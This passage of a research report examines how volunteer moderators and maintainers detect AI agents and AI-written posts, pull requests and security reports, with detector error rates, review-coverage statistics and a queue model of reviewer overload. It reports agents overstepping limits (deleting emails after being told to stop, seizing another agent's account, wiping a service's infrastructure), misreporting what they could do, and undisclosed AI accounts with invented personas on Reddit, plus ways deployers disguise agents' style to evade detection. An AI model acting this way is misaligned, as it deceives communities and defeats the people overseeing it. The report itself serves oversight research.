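Readers also struggle when a model has only reworked a person's draft. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people a mix of original and AI-altered posts. Participants judged 49% correctly and tended to assume a human author when unsure.

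People with experience of AI writing are much better at recognising it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 56.7% of AI articles but wrongly flagged 52.5% of human ones. Five readers who often used it caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. *Beyond Detection* (2026) recounts that when the five voted, they misjudged one article in 300. Moderators who have read thousands of AI posts may resemble the second group, but the experiment used whole articles, and the AI ones came from models that are now about two years old.

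Automatic detectors now do much better than most readers. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the detector Pangram with general AI models that were simply asked who had written a text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found very few false alarms. In that study, an earlier version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period that the study treats as free of AI text.

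Volunteers will probably get worse results than these. The texts that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, far longer than a typical forum comment. One moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that a detector had flagged every poem. Gemini's success rate fell to about 79% on human ideas that a model had written up or polished, and Pangram detected only about 71% of non-English AI text in the web study. Wiki Education found that Pangram made mistakes on lists and bibliographies.

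The choice of detector and settings also affects the results. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted essays labelled "mixed" as AI. Cost varies as well, and Desai and colleagues put it at $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

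### When AI posts are rare

Even a fairly good judge will make many false accusations if most posts come from people. Suppose AI wrote 5% of 1,000 posts, and a volunteer catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. All three percentages are assumptions. The first matches the share Gilbert gives for Reddit and Wikipedia. The other two make the volunteer less accurate than the frequent AI users in the reading experiment and far more accurate than the inexperienced readers.

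AI wrote 50 of the posts, and the volunteer catches 40 of them. People wrote the other 950, and the volunteer wrongly flags 5% of those, or 47.5 on average. That makes 87.5 flags, of which 47.5, or about 54%, are wrong.

The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above. It still assumes that AI wrote 5% of the posts.

| Who judges | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
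|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer (assumed rates) | 80% | 5% | 54% |
| Readers who rarely or never write with AI | 56.7% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Readers who often write with AI | 92.7% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, on test collections | 97% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, with its higher false-alarm rate on new articles | 97% | 0.5% | 9% |

The last row uses a rate that Desai and colleagues measured on recent news articles. It may be too pessimistic, because they could not confirm that people had written all the articles.

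The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI posts are. If AI wrote 40% of posts, Gilbert's upper figure for LinkedIn, only about 9% of the assumed volunteer's flags would be wrong. Volunteers concentrate on posts that already look odd, where the AI share is probably higher than average, so the actual share of wrong flags may be lower than 54%.

A second check can remove most wrong flags if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates and must confirm every flag. It would keep 32 of the 40 correct flags and only two or three of the 47.5 wrong ones. The share of flags that are wrong would fall to about 7%, but the two checks together would miss 18 of the 50 AI posts instead of 10. An account's history could serve as the second check. A second opinion on style would help less, since both judges may misread the same formal prose.

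### The people accused

Gilbert reports that AskHistorians members increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it, and that the accused are often real people with expertise. One was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The accusations fall disproportionately on English-language learners, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities.

The moderators remove public accusations, but they have banned real people they mistook for bots. Although they offer an appeal, Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after being falsely flagged. This is one moderator's account and gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how common this harm is.

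Experts may be especially likely to be wrongly accused, because a careful answer can look like AI output to inexperienced readers. Such readers in the 2025 experiment tended to attribute any neutral prose to AI. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that accusations come quickly in forums that ban AI images, and suggests that popular posts may be more likely to draw them.

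There is less evidence that current detectors share these biases. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. But OpenAI released that detector in 2019 to recognise text from its model GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the tools that moderators would use now.

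Some moderators wait before banning an account. One on r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, told Lloyd and colleagues that the team may watch an account for a while first. This protects innocent members, but it takes more of the moderators' time and lets a real agent keep posting.

### Whether style will keep working

In 2023, a moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that the team removed the obvious AI posts but "there has to be a lot that we're missing", and expected such posts to become more sophisticated. Members of r/changemyview later learned that researchers had been posting undisclosed AI comments there. Ramos sees no sign that people in general have become better at telling AI writing from human writing.

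Software can still detect many signs of AI writing. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on stories that appeared after the detectors' training had ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company behind 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which might help a volunteer in Shambaugh's position decide whom to contact. For eight other developers, it was right only 35% of the time. The strongest models attributed nearly all text from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, so a volunteer who relied on that answer would complain to the wrong company.

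Deployers can try to disguise an agent's style. Removing every label and product name barely affected Ghaleb's system for telling coding agents apart, whose F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.95. However, Ghaleb warns that a deployer could instruct an agent to write plainly, like a person. The experienced readers in the 2025 experiment stayed accurate when models were given that kind of instruction, but ordinary readers were not very accurate to begin with. As more people use models to polish their own writing, AI style becomes weaker evidence that a contributor is an agent, even if software detects the style reliably.

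Many code reviewers say they give less weight to a contributor's track record when they believe AI wrote a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. For changes they believed were AI-written, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. Twice as many would pause an AI-written change as a human-written one because it was unclear who took responsibility for the code. These figures come from reviewers' own reports, not from observing them. Working through critical cases can reveal a fault whoever wrote the code, but it takes far longer than spotting a familiar phrase.

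## How much agent activity volunteers examine and catch

Even a volunteer with perfect judgement can catch only what they look at. How much misbehaviour volunteers catch therefore depends on two numbers. Coverage is the share of agent activity that a person examines at all, and the detection rate is the share of examined misbehaviour that the examiner recognises:

share caught = coverage × detection rate

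Suppose agents make 1,000 contributions to a project, and 100 of them involve misbehaviour. If volunteers examine 40% of all contributions, they will see about 40 of those 100. If they recognise half of the 40, they catch 20% of the misbehaviour. Better judgement alone could raise this only to about 40%, because nobody examines the other 60 cases.

This calculation assumes that volunteers are as likely to open a harmful contribution as any other. With coverage still at 40%, volunteers who look first at whatever seems risky might open 70 of the 100 harmful contributions, and the share caught would rise to 35%. If the harmful contributions look routine, volunteers might open only ten, and the share would fall to 5%.

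Time to detection should be reported separately, because a count of catches includes late ones that may prevent nothing. A maintainer who notices malware before merging it stops it from running, but one who notices a month later can only warn the people who have already installed it.

Filtering poor work, enforcing bot rules and catching harmful conduct each have their own detection rate.

### How many pull requests a person looks at

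GitHub keeps the comments and approvals on every pull request, so researchers can count how often a person took part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users. It found no recorded review on 61% of the requests and reviews only by other AI agents on another 23%. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

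Of the 11,118 comments that people wrote, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated systems. Duma and colleagues class the other 65% as human review, but that category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which they could not reliably separate from real criticism. Instructions can also be a sign of checking, because someone who tells an agent to fix a particular bug has probably read the code.

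In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. This is some evidence that the low rate of human review is not specific to agents' work.

Coverage has also improved by one measure. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a sample of public repositories that had received pull requests from agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent requests that maintainers merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for requests from humans. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent's request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

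The results depend heavily on what counts as review:

| Measure | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible human review, popular repositories | 84% | not given | Duma and colleagues |
| No visible human review, repositories with both kinds | 69.9% | 69.2% | Duma and colleagues |
| Merged with no human review, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |
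| Merged with no human review, average project, whole period | 34.5% | 30.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Merged with no human review except by the author or the person who ran the agent, average project | 74.6% | 52.0% | Agarwal and colleagues |

The last two rows use the same data but differ in how they count the 40.1% of agents' requests that only the person who started the agent looked at. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Treating the agent as a tool is usually safer for assessing oversight, because a deployer who wants a change merged is poorly placed to object to it.

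Most of these deployers are insiders. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the person or account that submitted the request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Outsiders cannot merge their own requests, so much of the unreviewed agent code comes from people approving their own agents' work. It therefore provides little evidence of how volunteers treat a stranger's agent.

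Very fast merges have a similar explanation. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged in under a minute, which is too short to read most changes. But by its figures, OpenAI's Codex accounts for about 98% of those merges and GitHub's Copilot for almost none. The difference more likely reflects how people use the two products than how careful maintainers are. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) shows the same split. Its hand inspection of 364 merged requests found signs that a person had requested or made changes in 29 of Copilot's 49 requests, but in only one of Codex's 167.

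Some Codex users may have read the code in Codex itself before they opened a pull request. Treude and Baltes warn that review in a conversation with an agent leaves no comment on GitHub, so a researcher will class the change as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that silent approval also leads to undercounting, because a maintainer may read every line and merge without commenting. The software company Zed has turned off pull requests for one of its products, where 33 people had made 570 changes by mid-September 2026. Projects like this drop out of later samples.

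A maintainer has to merge a stranger's pull request, so someone should have at least looked at nearly every outside contribution that was accepted. The studies can't show how carefully maintainers looked, or how many rejected requests they read before closing them.

Evidence on how carefully reviewers check agents' work is mixed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers gradually approved more of agents' work and commented less. These findings could both be true if reviewers have more questions about agents' code at first and then get used to it.

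Reviewers also seem to choose what to skip. In projects that merged some requests unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This is sensible when time is limited, since a bad test usually does less damage than a bad fix, but it also gives attackers a reason to hide malicious code in tests.

Agarwal and colleagues' data end in February 2026, before agents' pull requests on GitHub grew sixfold, so the improvement they found may not have lasted.

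### AI accounts that moderators did not recognise

A detection rate is harder to measure because someone has to learn the truth later about contributions that looked innocent. The truth did come out in one case, on the Reddit debating forum r/changemyview.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that a University of Zurich team used undisclosed AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. The team wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments over roughly four months. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum copy of a news report, reports 34 accounts. The model invented personal histories for the accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma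 counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The moderators caught none of the accounts in four months, although they had a rule against bots. They learned of the accounts on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April.

We cannot tell from this zero whether moderators read some of the comments and suspected nothing, or never opened them because no member complained. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the forum's extensive rules as a way to keep discussions civil. A polite, well-argued comment gives members little reason to report it.

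Some members read the AI accounts' comments closely enough to be persuaded, and apparently believed a person had written them. Someone who starts a discussion can award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI accounts received 137 deltas.

Reddit's spam filters caught far more of the accounts than the moderators did. They eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 (62%), hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder. But a spam filter may react to an account's age or posting pattern, so these bans do not show that Reddit had recognised AI writing. They also do not show how many people had read the comments before a filter acted.

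The Zurich accounts were not quite agents like those in this report's other cases. The researchers told the moderators, in a message that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that they had written none of the comments but had manually reviewed each one. That review could have removed mistakes that would have exposed an unsupervised agent. The experiment also covers only one forum and the models of early 2025, so it shows that a community can miss all of a few dozen AI accounts, but it doesn't show that communities usually do.

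### Flawed patches, a backdoor and hoaxes

People deceived volunteers long before agents did, and three of these older cases give some idea of how well volunteers detect deliberate deception.

In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested the people who review changes to Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Without asking the maintainers for permission, they used false names to submit small code changes that appeared to fix a minor problem but would have introduced a security flaw. When Linux developers learned of the work in 2021, they stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

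The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a committee that kernel developers elect, investigated and reported in May 2021 that developers had either caught or ignored every invalid patch. It concluded that the review process had worked. Counting ignored patches as successes is the right way to judge the security of Linux, since none of the flaws went in, but it overstates how well reviewers detect flaws. A maintainer who ignores a patch has not recognised the flaw in it, and the code stays out only because Linux requires approval first.

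The test was also very small, because the researchers sent no more than five patches under the false names. Even if reviewers had caught all five flaws, their true detection rate could have been as low as 55%, because at that rate they would still catch all five about one time in 20.

The investigation was more informative about ordinary mistakes. Developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university, nearly all made in good faith. They found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 more that later changes had already corrected. Reviewers had originally accepted all 64, about 15% of the total. We can't calculate what share of faulty contributions reviewers missed, because nobody counted the ones they caught. But the result does show that a well-run project with expert reviewers accepts a fair amount of faulty code even when contributors aren't trying to hide the faults.

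The people who attacked XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, instead got past review by gaining a trusted role in the project. Using an account named Jia Tan, they began contributing in 2021 and did useful work for about two years. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that the overworked volunteer maintainer was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given the attackers control of many of the computers that installed it.

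Review could hardly have helped, because by then the attacker, Jia Tan, was the one reviewing changes. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so someone who read every change in the repository would still have missed part of the attack.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while investigating something else. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second too long. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. By then, several test versions of Linux had included the backdoored tool, but most of the stable versions that businesses use had not. The discovery came in time to prevent serious harm, but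 it depended on a performance bug in the backdoor and one person's curiosity about the slowdown.

In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Kumar, West and Leskovec studied thousands of Wikipedia hoaxes, which they defined as articles about things somebody had made up. Editors flagged about 90% within an hour of a volunteer's first routine check of the new page. About 1% survived for more than a year, and a few of those attracted many readers and links from other websites.

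In a separate test, people saw a hoax beside a genuine article and had to identify the hoax. They were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A program that also considered who had created the article and how other pages linked to it scored 86%. The participants were paid online workers, not Wikipedia editors, so experienced editors might well do better. The gap still suggests that checking an article's creator and the links to it is more productive than rereading its text.

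The hoax study is probably the best available evidence on how quickly volunteers detect deception, but it includes only hoaxes that someone had exposed by 2016. Leaving out hoaxes that were still undetected makes the editors look faster than they were.

These cases suggest that volunteers catch crude deception quickly and patient deception late, if at all. They don't show how often volunteers catch agents. An agent might be easier to catch than Jia Tan because it makes odd mistakes, or harder because its deployer can run hundreds of accounts for long periods at little cost.

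### Counting incidents from public posts

Several organisations now count AI misbehaviour directly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the largest count that covers all AI companies, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the count works.

Researchers searched X for posts that mentioned an AI product, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence that an AI had pursued a goal its user did not intend, concealed what it was doing, or both. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging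 duplicates left 698 incidents.

Most of the evidence was fairly weak. Three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest qualifying mark, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. Only one incident received the highest score given, an 8. It was the attack on Scott Shambaugh at matplotlib, which a volunteer had noticed and documented.

That incident was also unusual because most of the others happened on the deployer's own computer or accounts. One agent archived or deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Another took over a second agent's account after its own user revoked its access to a chat service. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the 2026 figures came from software developers using AI at work. The count therefore consists mainly of incidents that deployers noticed with their own agents, so it is of little use for estimating how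 much volunteers see.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that agents may have misbehaved more often, more people may have used them, or users may have become keener to post good evidence.

Later figures also make the trend hard to interpret. By August the count for 2026 had passed 1,600. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts July's total at over 300, nearly double June's and about the same as that of February and March. Agents were far more active by then, so the similar totals could mean that they had become better behaved, but posting habits and the counting method may also have changed.

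An incident enters the count only if a user notices it, considers it important, and posts it on X with a screenshot or link, and the post then matches the search terms and scores highly enough. Suppose users notice 30% of incidents and post 5% of those, and the search and scoring pick up half of the posts. The count would then include 0.75% of incidents. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the share that users post doubled to 10%, the count would double even if agents behaved the same.

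Public counts can still establish that a type of misbehaviour occurs outside laboratories, and a sudden jump can help researchers decide where to look. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage, contained only a small fraction of their incidents. But as they acknowledge, calculating a rate would also require the number of interactions in which an agent could have misbehaved but did not.

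### Why catches alone give no rate

A list of volunteers' successes can't show what share of agent misbehaviour they catch, because that share also depends on how much goes unnoticed. Volunteers or other outsiders spotted the agents in the four 2026 cases described earlier. If they missed one similar agent that year, they caught 80%, but if they missed 396, they caught 1%.

Counting more catches, such as the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop, doesn't show what share of misbehaviour volunteers catch. That share can fall even as catches rise, if misbehaviour grows faster.

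One way to estimate how many agents go unnoticed is to have two groups search independently and compare their lists. For example, one group might find 20 agents and the other 15, with 10 appearing on both lists. The first group found two-thirds of the second group's agents, so its 20 may be two-thirds of the total, which would be about 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if some agents are hidden too well for either group to find, which is likely for the agents that matter most.

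A deployer's logs can provide more complete evidence, as they did when the AI Security Institute reviewed all of its own test runs. Researchers can also plant test cases, as the Minnesota and Zurich teams did, and count how many the volunteers catch. Both teams did this without consent, which took up the volunteers' time and damaged their trust. A community's leaders could agree to a test in advance without telling the people who do the daily checking. According to Administrata, the r/changemyview moderators had already helped more than a dozen academic teams, so they did not oppose research in general.

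### Misbehaviour that volunteers cannot see

Even if volunteers examined every public contribution, they would miss a great deal of misbehaviour, because they cannot see private repositories, company networks or a deployer's own machine. In one incident described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code deleted a service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Outsiders know about it only because someone chose to make it public. Many companies would prefer to keep such an accident quiet, and their employees may not be free to discuss it.

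Volunteers also cannot see attacks on private systems, such as the break-in at Hugging Face that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines.

An agent that only reads pages on a public site leaves no edit or post for volunteers to examine, even if it copies personal information or overloads the servers. Volunteers also cannot see private messages unless a recipient reports them.

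Other misbehaviour is public, but each post looks harmless on its own. A moderator who reads one comment by a supposed trauma counsellor has no particular reason to doubt it. The deception at r/changemyview would have been much more obvious to someone who could see that the same people controlled all 34 accounts, and Reddit was better placed to discover that than the forum's moderators were.

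## When more arrives than volunteers can review

Volunteers have limited time, so the share of contributions they review also depends on how many arrive. Reviewers reach saturation when more contributions arrive than they can examine as carefully as they intend. They then have to let contributions wait, spend less time on each one, or skip some.

### A model of the review queue

Suppose a project's volunteers can spend 20 hours a week on reviewing, and each item takes them half an hour on average. They can review 40 items a week. If H is the number of volunteer hours a week and s is the number of hours per item, then:

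capacity = H / s

load = arrivals / capacity

At 30 items a week the load is 75%, and the volunteers can keep up. But contributions arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms from time to time even though there are enough hours in the week as a whole. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is:

mean time to a decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

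The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that the volunteers spread their hours over the week and take items in order.

| Items arriving per week | Load | Average number waiting or under review | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 3 | 0.7 days |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 1.8 days |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 3.5 days |
| 39 | 97.5% | 39 | 7 days |
| 45 | 112.5% | grows by 5 a week | keeps rising |

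As more items arrive, the time to a decision rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Going from 30 items a week to 38 adds 27% to the work but makes the average contributor wait five times as long. Maintainers who have coped with years of gradual growth may therefore get little warning before delays become long.

If 45 items arrive each week, the backlog reaches 260 after a year. If arrivals then fell back to 30 a week, the volunteers could clear only ten old items a week and would need another six months to clear the backlog. Something similar happened much faster on DseWiki, where the clean-up went on for weeks after the agents' main wave of edits had stopped.

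A project can also become overloaded even if arrivals stay the same. If the average review takes 35 minutes instead of 30, capacity drops to 34 items a week. If a volunteer who gave two hours a week leaves, it drops to 36. Either change would overload a project that receives 38 items a week, and the extra pressure might lead another volunteer to leave.

In real queues, maintainers pick out whatever looks urgent or easy, and contributors get tired of waiting. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which pull requests stalled because maintainers did not respond or contributors lost interest. A real backlog may therefore stop growing sooner than the model predicts, partly because people with useful changes have given up.

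### Less time for each item

Volunteers can avoid a backlog by reviewing faster. If 160 items arrive in a week, 20 hours of reviewing allows seven and a half minutes for each. Nobody has to wait long, but the volunteers examine very few items properly. Alternatively, they could give 40 items the full half hour and leave the other 120 unread.

Volunteers who have time to review only a quarter of the items properly could instead skim all of them. The better choice depends on what kind of problem they are looking for. If they spot 80% of problems in a half-hour review, reviewing a quarter of the items would catch 20% of all problems. Skimming every item for seven minutes would catch more if they could spot more than 20% of problems in that time.

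A quick look would probably be enough to identify slop, judging by how quickly maintainers closed many of the requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample. It is much less likely to expose well-hidden malicious code, like the dropper at myNetwork, or to settle whether a security report is real.

Volunteers who respond to overload by skimming may therefore still filter out poor work quite well but become worse at catching harmful conduct. A count of unreviewed contributions would not show this decline, because they would still be reviewing every contribution.

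### How close projects are to their limits

ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverts likely vandalism on Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, 2013) reports on this natural experiment: without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors and other tools eventually reverted them, so Wikipedia had enough spare capacity to absorb the work, but readers saw the damage for longer. In the model above, the same doubling occurs when arrivals rise from 30 to 35 a week.

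The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) provides the best recent survey evidence on software projects. The software company Red Hat sponsored the survey, which covered 234 contributors and maintainers. Among maintainers, 59% reported more incoming contributions since the rise of generative AI. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop.

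Projects with more than 50 contributors fared worst. According to Rudra (2026) in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, 69% of their maintainers reported more contributions, and 64% said reviews now took longer. Estimated slop was 31%. The maintainers' most common concerns were burnout (63%) and the quality of contributions (60%). Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, attributes the longer reviews to submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper testing or an understanding of how the project fits together.

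Large projects struggle most, although they have more people to share the work. In the queue model, a project with ten times the reviewers and ten times the arrivals has only a tenth of the wait, because a free reviewer can take whatever comes in. In large projects, arrivals must therefore have grown faster than reviewers, or the time each item takes must have risen more than in small projects. The survey gives some support to both explanations. Deployers also have more to gain from a merged change in a famous project than in an obscure one.

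The survey gives a rough idea of how common these problems are. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media and through partners, including Red Hat. The slop figure is an average of 111 people's guesses. The difference between 63% and 60% is too small to show that maintainers worry more about burnout than about quality.

Activity records show more modest growth, at least for 2025. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 294 popular GitHub repositories with more than 1.2 million pull requests. They used activity from 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like without a surge of AI-assisted work. Pull requests were 6.8% above the prediction, or about 520 extra a week across all the repositories. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than predicted.

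The effect of an average increase of 6.8% depends on how close a project already is to its review capacity. In the model, a project that had been receiving 30 items a week would see its wait rise from 0.7 to 0.9 days. A project that had been receiving 38 would exceed its capacity of 40.

The increase was also uneven. At Kibana, a data analysis tool developed by the company Elastic, the weekly average rose from 364 pull requests in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 is about a third as large as the estimated excess for the whole sample, although Afroz and colleagues calculated the two figures differently. Paid employees may have done much of the extra reviewing at Kibana.

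People who contributed to a repository only once fared much worse. The share of their pull requests that maintainers merged was 18%, or about nine percentage points, below the prediction. This fits maintainers' complaints about strangers who send AI-generated changes and disappear. But most of the extra pull requests came from repeat contributors, who submitted nearly 500 a week, compared with about 25 from one-time contributors.

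The merge rate could be lower because strangers' work got worse, or because busy maintainers became less willing to help them improve it. Afroz and colleagues did not measure waiting times, which might have helped to separate these explanations. The difference matters to well-meaning newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had put them off.

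Afroz and colleagues could not see which contributions involved AI, and they had no comparison group unaffected by AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the result. They checked their method by testing it with a false start date for the surge, January 2024. It correctly found no change in pull requests but wrongly found one in issues, so its results for issues are less reliable. They also excluded accounts marked as bots, which would leave out some AI agents, and their data ends in December 2025, before the steep growth in 2026.

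More discussion per item could also use up capacity. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that people go through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. They measured rounds by counting the comments in each conversation attached to a particular block of code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

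If reviews took 11.8% longer as a result, the model project's capacity would fall from 40 items a week to about 36. With 30 items arriving each week, decisions would take 1.2 days instead of 0.7. But comment counts are a poor measure of review time, since a comment can take ten seconds to write or follow an hour of reading. The agents also wrote some of the extra comments. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then later said it could not create one.

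The result also rests on a small part of the data, the 2.3% of conversations that began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Zhong and colleagues chose 300 projects that already used AI reviewers heavily, so conversations in a volunteer project without such tools might be quite different.

### How good reports overloaded curl

Saturation is easier to see in the history of curl, the data transfer tool, because its lead developer has written about every stage. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Seven experienced maintainers handled them. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took between a few hours and several days and generally involved more than one person.

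Many of the reports were AI inventions. In the slides for a talk called *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one that described a problem with a nonexistent function, a crash that had never happened, and a fictitious debugging session. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in 20 or 30, and they quote a description of seven reports arriving within 16 hours.

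Curl ended its six-year-old bug bounty in January 2026, according to Afroz and colleagues, though Stenberg's slides date the change to 1 February. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that by April, Stenberg was saying that slop reports had stopped. He said curl was instead getting a growing number of very good reports, nearly all made with the help of AI.

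Ending the payments probably discouraged some people from sending rubbish, but it can't explain why good reports increased. Better AI models and tools are a more likely cause. Since both changes happened within a few months, there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

The good reports then overloaded the team. In *ignore the slop* (22 October 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. His *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 describes several days with about ten new reports each. He spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, and the team had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with.

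Ten reports a day is about 20 times the rate of the previous September. If each report took four hours, within the range of two to eight that Robinson gave Axios, the old rate would require about 14 hours of work a week and the new one 280, or 40 hours from each member of a team of seven. Reports did not keep arriving at that rate for months, but a team with other work could hardly sustain it for long.

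A good report can take more of a maintainer's time than slop. Maintainers can close a report once they know it is false, but with a plausible one they have to understand the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and judge how serious it is. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours or days for each issue, and longer for higher-quality reports. The fix is usually quick. AI tools are good at finding bugs but still poor at judging whether a bug endangers anyone, so most of the work left for people is this slow assessment.

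The reports are also long and repetitive, and several people may run the same tools and report the same flaw. Other reports describe combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

Stenberg rejects the suggestion that curl could ignore AI-assisted reports, because real flaws would then remain in software that other people rely on. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he says the team considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities. But somebody else could still register a flaw that curl had refused to list, because CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process. Some curl developers also sell support, so they have a contractual duty to keep the software secure. They are not typical volunteers, and a maintainer with no customers would be freer to walk away.

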